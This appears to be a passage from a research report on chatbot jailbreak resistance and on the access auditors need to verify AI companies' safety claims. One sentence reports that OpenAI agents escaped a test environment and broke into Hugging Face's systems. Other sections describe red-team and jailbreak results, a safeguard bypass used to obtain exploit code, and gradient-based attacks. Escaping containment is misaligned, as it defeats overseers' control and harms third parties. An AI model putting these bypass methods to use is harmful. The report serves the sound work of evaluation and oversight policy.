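| Attempts, shared attacks | 15,652 | 15,652 | 15,652 |
| Success rate, shared attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, one-shot attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

On the shared attacks, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was three times the rate against Fable 5, the version it replaced. The gap is wider if all five judges have to agree that an attack succeeded, with rates of 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 is less certain, because Opus 4.8 does slightly worse if one or two judges are enough to count an attack as successful.

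The main problem is that Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may have been more effective. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with both kinds of attack, but that the gap was huge for the one-shot attack and zero for the adaptive one among requests that got a reply. The paper's figures for that adaptive comparison are 9.7% and 12.1%, however, so the gap wasn't zero. A stronger attacker might also help more in a one-shot attack, which depends entirely on the wording of a single message.

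Franco's better argument comes from the child safety results. In this category, the adaptive attack succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. This shows that the models themselves differ, although the newer attacker could still have inflated the other results. Franco defends the direction of the overall change but not its exact size, and has not rerun the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker.

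Anthropic's own tests also suggest that the model's own guardrails became weaker, although they included no one-shot or adaptive attacks like Franco's. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies more often than Fable 5, but claude.ai's prompt removed the difference. Franco did not try to reproduce the full product, with its system prompt, filters and account monitoring, so the attacks would probably succeed less often on claude.ai.

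Fable 5's advantage came partly from often not replying. It returned text in 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers may have caused some of the missing replies, since Anthropic's API applies them by default. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the adaptive attack worked about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). The one-shot attack's success rates still differed clearly between models, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

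A blank reply protects the public as effectively as a written refusal. But a system that often returns nothing may also leave harmless questions unanswered. Franco's requests were all harmful, so the study can't show how often that happens.

The clearest sign of progress is that the fixed disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The institute used different attacks in 2024, but attackers can no longer count on simple, well-known tricks to work against these models.

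### Which subjects are best protected?

The three Claude models failed on different subjects. On the shared attacks, Opus 4.8 gave harmful replies to 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, and to 21.9% of those about exploiting software flaws. Both Fable models were at or near zero on these subjects. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three for misinformation, at 21.7%.

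This fits what Anthropic has published about Fable's classifiers, which cover hacking and biology but not fraud or manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute has seen the same unevenness in other systems, and explains that companies often build a classifier for one subject, which leaves the others less protected. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous, but a novelist or a counsellor may well ask how an abuser controls a partner.

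The institute found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak, while refusing others on the same subject.

An average across all subjects can therefore hide the results that matter most to a particular reader. A government worried about cyberattacks would prefer either Fable model to Opus 4.8. A company building an app for teenagers would worry more about Fable 5.1's results on manipulation, although that model did slightly better than Fable 5 on child safety.

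### The gap between companies

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested models from four companies under identical conditions. It ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and related threats, and estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

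| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber requests, $58 for every subject tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

The figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging what a real attack would cost. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and puts in little effort. With an expert's help, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks, so the two models it failed to break may be vulnerable to those. But all four models faced the same test, and a difference of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss as noise.

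The security company F5 publishes a monthly index with a similar pattern. In July 2026, the security scores of the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3, according to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026). Their average capability scores ranged only from roughly 38% to 53%. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reports that in August, Fable 5 entered the index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but that interest doesn't explain why its ranking agrees with FAR.AI's at the top and bottom.

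These differences matter to the public because strong guardrails on Claude do little to stop an attacker who can get the same information from Grok. FAR.AI argues that companies with weaker guardrails could catch up by using defences that their competitors already use. The institute's finding that resistance depends mainly on companies' effort supports this.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are usually much easier to break. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, estimates the difference in effort at about 15-fold. People who run the weights themselves can cheaply train away the refusals and don't have to install any classifiers. Franco's attackers were open-weight Qwen models with the refusals removed.

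Some open-weight models have become better at resisting jailbreak prompts. In July, F5 Labs reported that one had a security score that only closed models had reached a few months earlier. But GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 46.58 for security, even though it came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability. By August, F5 Labs found that open-weight models were catching up with closed models on capability but not on security.

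Even a high security score means less for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them. The score measures only how well the model resists attacks made through prompts, which is relevant to a business that offers the model to its customers.

Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that this can work without making the model much less useful, but says it is unclear how precisely developers can do it.

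When a dangerous ability first appears in a few well-defended closed models, their guardrails can still give governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper or open-weight models acquire it. Guardrails that take seven hours to break instead of ten minutes make that time more useful, even though they don't keep out every expert.

### Results from recent system cards and bounties

In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find and turn into an attack, works for many different tasks, and gives attackers much more than they could get elsewhere. The company doesn't rule out lesser weaknesses.

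Two outside organisations tried to get Fable 5.1 to help with hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, and Fable alone never gave it a complete working exploit. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy allows the requests Fable had answered. In four of these cases, the testers got a working exploit after also using a weaker model. The other organisation, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

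A third company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker with 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With only 100 harmful questions, the true success rate for such questions could be as high as about 3%.

In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker, which can send up to 400 messages per task, about as well as Fable 5 did. This doesn't conflict with Franco's results, because Anthropic's test covers only cyberattacks. Franco also found very low rates for both models in that category (0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1) and much larger differences between them in other categories. A reader of only Anthropic's cyber tests could miss that Fable 5.1 had become weaker on other subjects.

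As with METR's tests, Anthropic reported the results in its own card, and it also decided which of the possible breaks counted. It describes the four exploits in enough detail for readers to question that decision, which they could not do from a success rate alone.

Before launching Fable 5 in June, Anthropic held a bounty in which participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, according to XOOMAR. People spent much longer on the company's February 2025 demo, and a participant did find one. The newer result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much the system had improved because the two tests differed in hours and participants.

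Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, because a chatbot's answer can technically break a company's rules without giving anyone a dangerous ability.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Given what happened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it isn't safe to assume without testing that the new version resists jailbreaks as well as the last one.

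### How quickly do companies fix weaknesses?

One fix with known dates began when Amazon researchers reported that they had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

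On 30 June, 18 days later, the company announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 18 days included time spent reviewing the evidence and negotiating with the government, so training the classifier may have taken less time. The public doesn't know when Amazon's researchers first found the weakness. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

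Anthropic considers the weakness minor. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

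The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying initial countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also started a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

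Other weaknesses have lasted much longer. In September 2025, researchers told four companies about a procedure that could get their chatbots to reproduce long passages from books. It still worked on some of the chatbots 90 days later. The companies may have considered copyright less urgent than hacking, and no government had forced them to take a product offline.

With a closed model, the company can at least install a fix for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

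## What access would let outsiders check companies' claims?

The access outsiders need depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can show that a chatbot sometimes fails. But someone independent has to see a company's records or servers to confirm that it left a dataset out of training, or that it deploys the same model it tested.

### Why queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access can prove a failure exists by finding a prompt that causes it, but can't prove that no such prompt exists. A chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

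An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would make a harmful reply more or less likely. This is usually more efficient than guessing new wordings, and it finds attacks that people would rarely think of, such as strings of apparent gibberish. Researchers used this method on an open-weight model to develop attacks that turned out to be among the most effective on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models.

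Casper and colleagues also give an example that uses activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, she can compare its replies to liberals and conservatives, but only on the questions she thinks to ask. With activations, she can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier fails, she has better evidence that the chatbot doesn't treat them differently. But a better classifier might still succeed, and researchers can explain only some of a model's answers even with full access. The case for white-box access is stronger for finding attacks than for explaining behaviour.

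*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that queries have advantages too, since they work on systems of any design and carry less risk than deeper access.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap in a model's treatment of two groups, which would be 15 percentage points if the model approved 70% of one group and 55% of the other. More queries and a larger auditor helped more in this task than access to the internals.

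In another task, a simulated developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the internals was decisive for catching this. When the auditor tried to detect lies by four open-weight language models, seeing one hidden layer gave most of the improvement, and seeing more layers didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers, so their results may not carry over to chatbots. Overall, the findings still suggest a regulator should decide what it wants to find out before deciding how much access to demand.

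### Three claims and how to check them

| Claim | What queries can show | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "We excluded this dataset from training" | Grounds for doubt, if the model reproduces text found only in that dataset | The training data, the filtering records and evidence that the model came from them |
| "Our classifier blocks 99% of attacks" | How often attacks fail against the whole system | The classifier by itself, the model without it and the company's test set |
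| "We deploy the model we tested" | A change in the replies, if someone saved earlier ones | A copy of the tested model and records from the servers that run the chatbot |

The weights are little help in checking the claim about the dataset because they contain no list of documents, so an auditor has to search the training data itself. Such access is possible, since IBM let the auditing firm Schellman see its training data and a court order set terms for inspecting OpenAI's. But the auditor also needs to know that the company has handed over all the data it used.

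The developer could save the weights at regular intervals during training and record the order of the data. An auditor would then pick a stretch between two saves at random, repeat the training on the declared data, and check that the result matches the next saved weights, allowing for rounding. If the developer mixed hidden data into every stretch, a single check could reveal it. If it used the data in only one stretch out of 100, an auditor who repeats ten has a 10% chance of picking the right one and needs about a tenth of the compute used for the full training run. Even a perfect check would miss indirect influence. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its earlier models, and that text could include something those models had learned from an excluded book.

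The auditor checking the classifier first needs to know which attacks the 99% refers to. She should rerun the company's own test and then try attacks the developer hasn't seen. If she tries 1,000 and ten get through, the true share blocked is probably between 98.2% and 99.5% for attacks of that kind. She also needs access to the model without the classifier, to see which attacks the model would refuse on its own, and a sample of ordinary conversations, to measure how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

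To check a company's claim that its public chatbot is the version that was tested, an independent body could keep a sealed copy of that version and compare its replies with those from the public service, as researchers already do with open-weight models. Signed records from secure hardware would be stronger evidence. They would have to cover the system prompt, classifiers and routing as well as the weights, and the checks would have to be repeated after every update.

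### Who already sees more than the public?

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best example of a government tester. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. The UK government's agreements with both companies include commitments to work with the institute.

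Beaumont, then the institute's director, doesn't say what its staff could see inside the two companies' systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the institute's tests and those of its US counterpart as examples of deeper access than outsiders usually get. The public sees only part of the results. For example, the institute didn't name the chatbots in its 2024 jailbreak tests.

The institute gets its money from the UK government but relies on the companies for access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until US officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US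 review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution is reasonable, because the access is voluntary and another government has already interrupted it.

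Private non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have also had deeper access in pilot projects. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators often get only black-box access and only days to do their work. It proposes three standard levels of access, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. If companies used such levels, readers of a system card could see at once how much an evaluator had been able to check.

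METR's investigation of OpenAI in August shows that even investigators working inside a company can have limited access. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The mandatory reporting rules in California's SB 53 did not cover the incident.

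Anthropic and OpenAI are now bringing in outside reviewers. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, which means Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic. Anthropic is paying Faculty, and acknowledged in the announcement that evaluation shouldn't work this way, according to an article linked in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

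What these reviewers may publish is in dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes secret details but does not approve whole reports, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts.

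Some developers also run programmes for selected researchers. Casper and colleagues mention OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, in which outside experts help the company test its models. Such programmes give researchers useful access, but the company chooses who takes part.

### What independent researchers risk

Most researchers have no special agreement with the company and test chatbots through ordinary accounts. Terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model, but a researcher may have to do either to find a flaw. The company can then close her account, which could end the study. It could also sue her for breach of contract or, in the United States, perhaps under anti-hacking law. Account bans are the more immediate problem, and they were one reason Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their jailbreak study.

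In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or other independent body could vet researchers, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

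*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) went further and proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on the one for software security. A researcher would fill in a standard report with the model version, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the likely harm. Developers would accept reports about more than security, and a shared centre would pass each report to every company affected. Sharing reports would be particularly useful for jailbreaks, because one that works on ChatGPT may also work on Claude or Gemini.

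Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic runs a standing bounty and accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. The security programme that counted towards OpenAI's 2025 transparency score excluded jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes are narrower than a general safe harbour, because a bounty for hacking may not protect a researcher who studies biased medical advice.

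### Inspection powers and promises

The European Commission has had the strongest public powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

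In principle, these powers could let the Commission check all three claims in the table. The public may learn much less, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. It could announce that a company broke the rules without publishing the evidence.

The American commitments are voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX (which owns the Grok developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

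The auditors' work has no deadline. In January, outsiders may be able to verify that each company has hired an auditor, but they won't know from that whether a chatbot is safe. They would need to know what the auditor could inspect, what it found and what the company removed from the report.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is weaker still. Its signatories include six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA considers the Call too weak. It gives outsiders no new way to verify a company's claims, and no agreed standard for disputing a signatory's decision that a test isn't appropriate.

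### Leaks, trade secrets, independence and cost

Companies worry that auditors could leak a model's weights or take secrets to a rival. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can study a model without being able to copy it. Auditors could run white-box tests through a special research API while the weights stay on the company's servers, or write tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. The API would need careful design because even limited outputs can leak information, as researchers showed when they recovered part of OpenAI's models from log probabilities. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

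Companies could give auditors unrestricted access in a secure room on their premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. AI auditors could sign the same kind of confidentiality agreements that employees sign, and employees may pose a greater risk of leaks because rival developers regularly recruit them. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having lab staff watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two labs at once. The ban seems reasonable, but staff who watch every step could discourage evaluators from asking awkward questions.

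Protecting trade secrets in the published report is harder, because the details a company most wants to hide may be the ones readers need to judge a risk. It helps if reviewers can at least disclose that the company made large cuts, but it would be better if someone other than the company decided which cuts were justified.

Independence is a serious problem while companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing has the same problem, which US law addresses with common standards and conflict-of-interest rules. AI auditing has no comparable system yet. A regulator could also collect fees from the companies and assign the auditors itself. In September, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

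Evaluators that companies don't pay can also face doubts. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to the effective altruism movement. Government testers may come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Several auditors with different funders would make it easier to notice when one was too lenient.

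Cryptography could reduce the need to trust an auditor. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates one method. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data and weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the developer from changing them later. It then publishes a proof that training on that data produced those weights. If an author asks whether her book is in the data, the developer can run the search and prove that the answer is correct without revealing anything else. The search has to allow for near matches, because the developer could have trained on a slightly altered copy of the book.

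The team demonstrated this on recommendation systems and image classifiers, which are far smaller than a chatbot. The calculations still take far too much computing power for a model trained on trillions of tokens. On-site inspection costs money, but companies can afford it, and it requires no new mathematics. Goyal and colleagues add that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. A company that refuses to show its activations could therefore offer free queries instead. That would help an auditor test for bias, but it would help much less in catching a developer that falsifies its answers.
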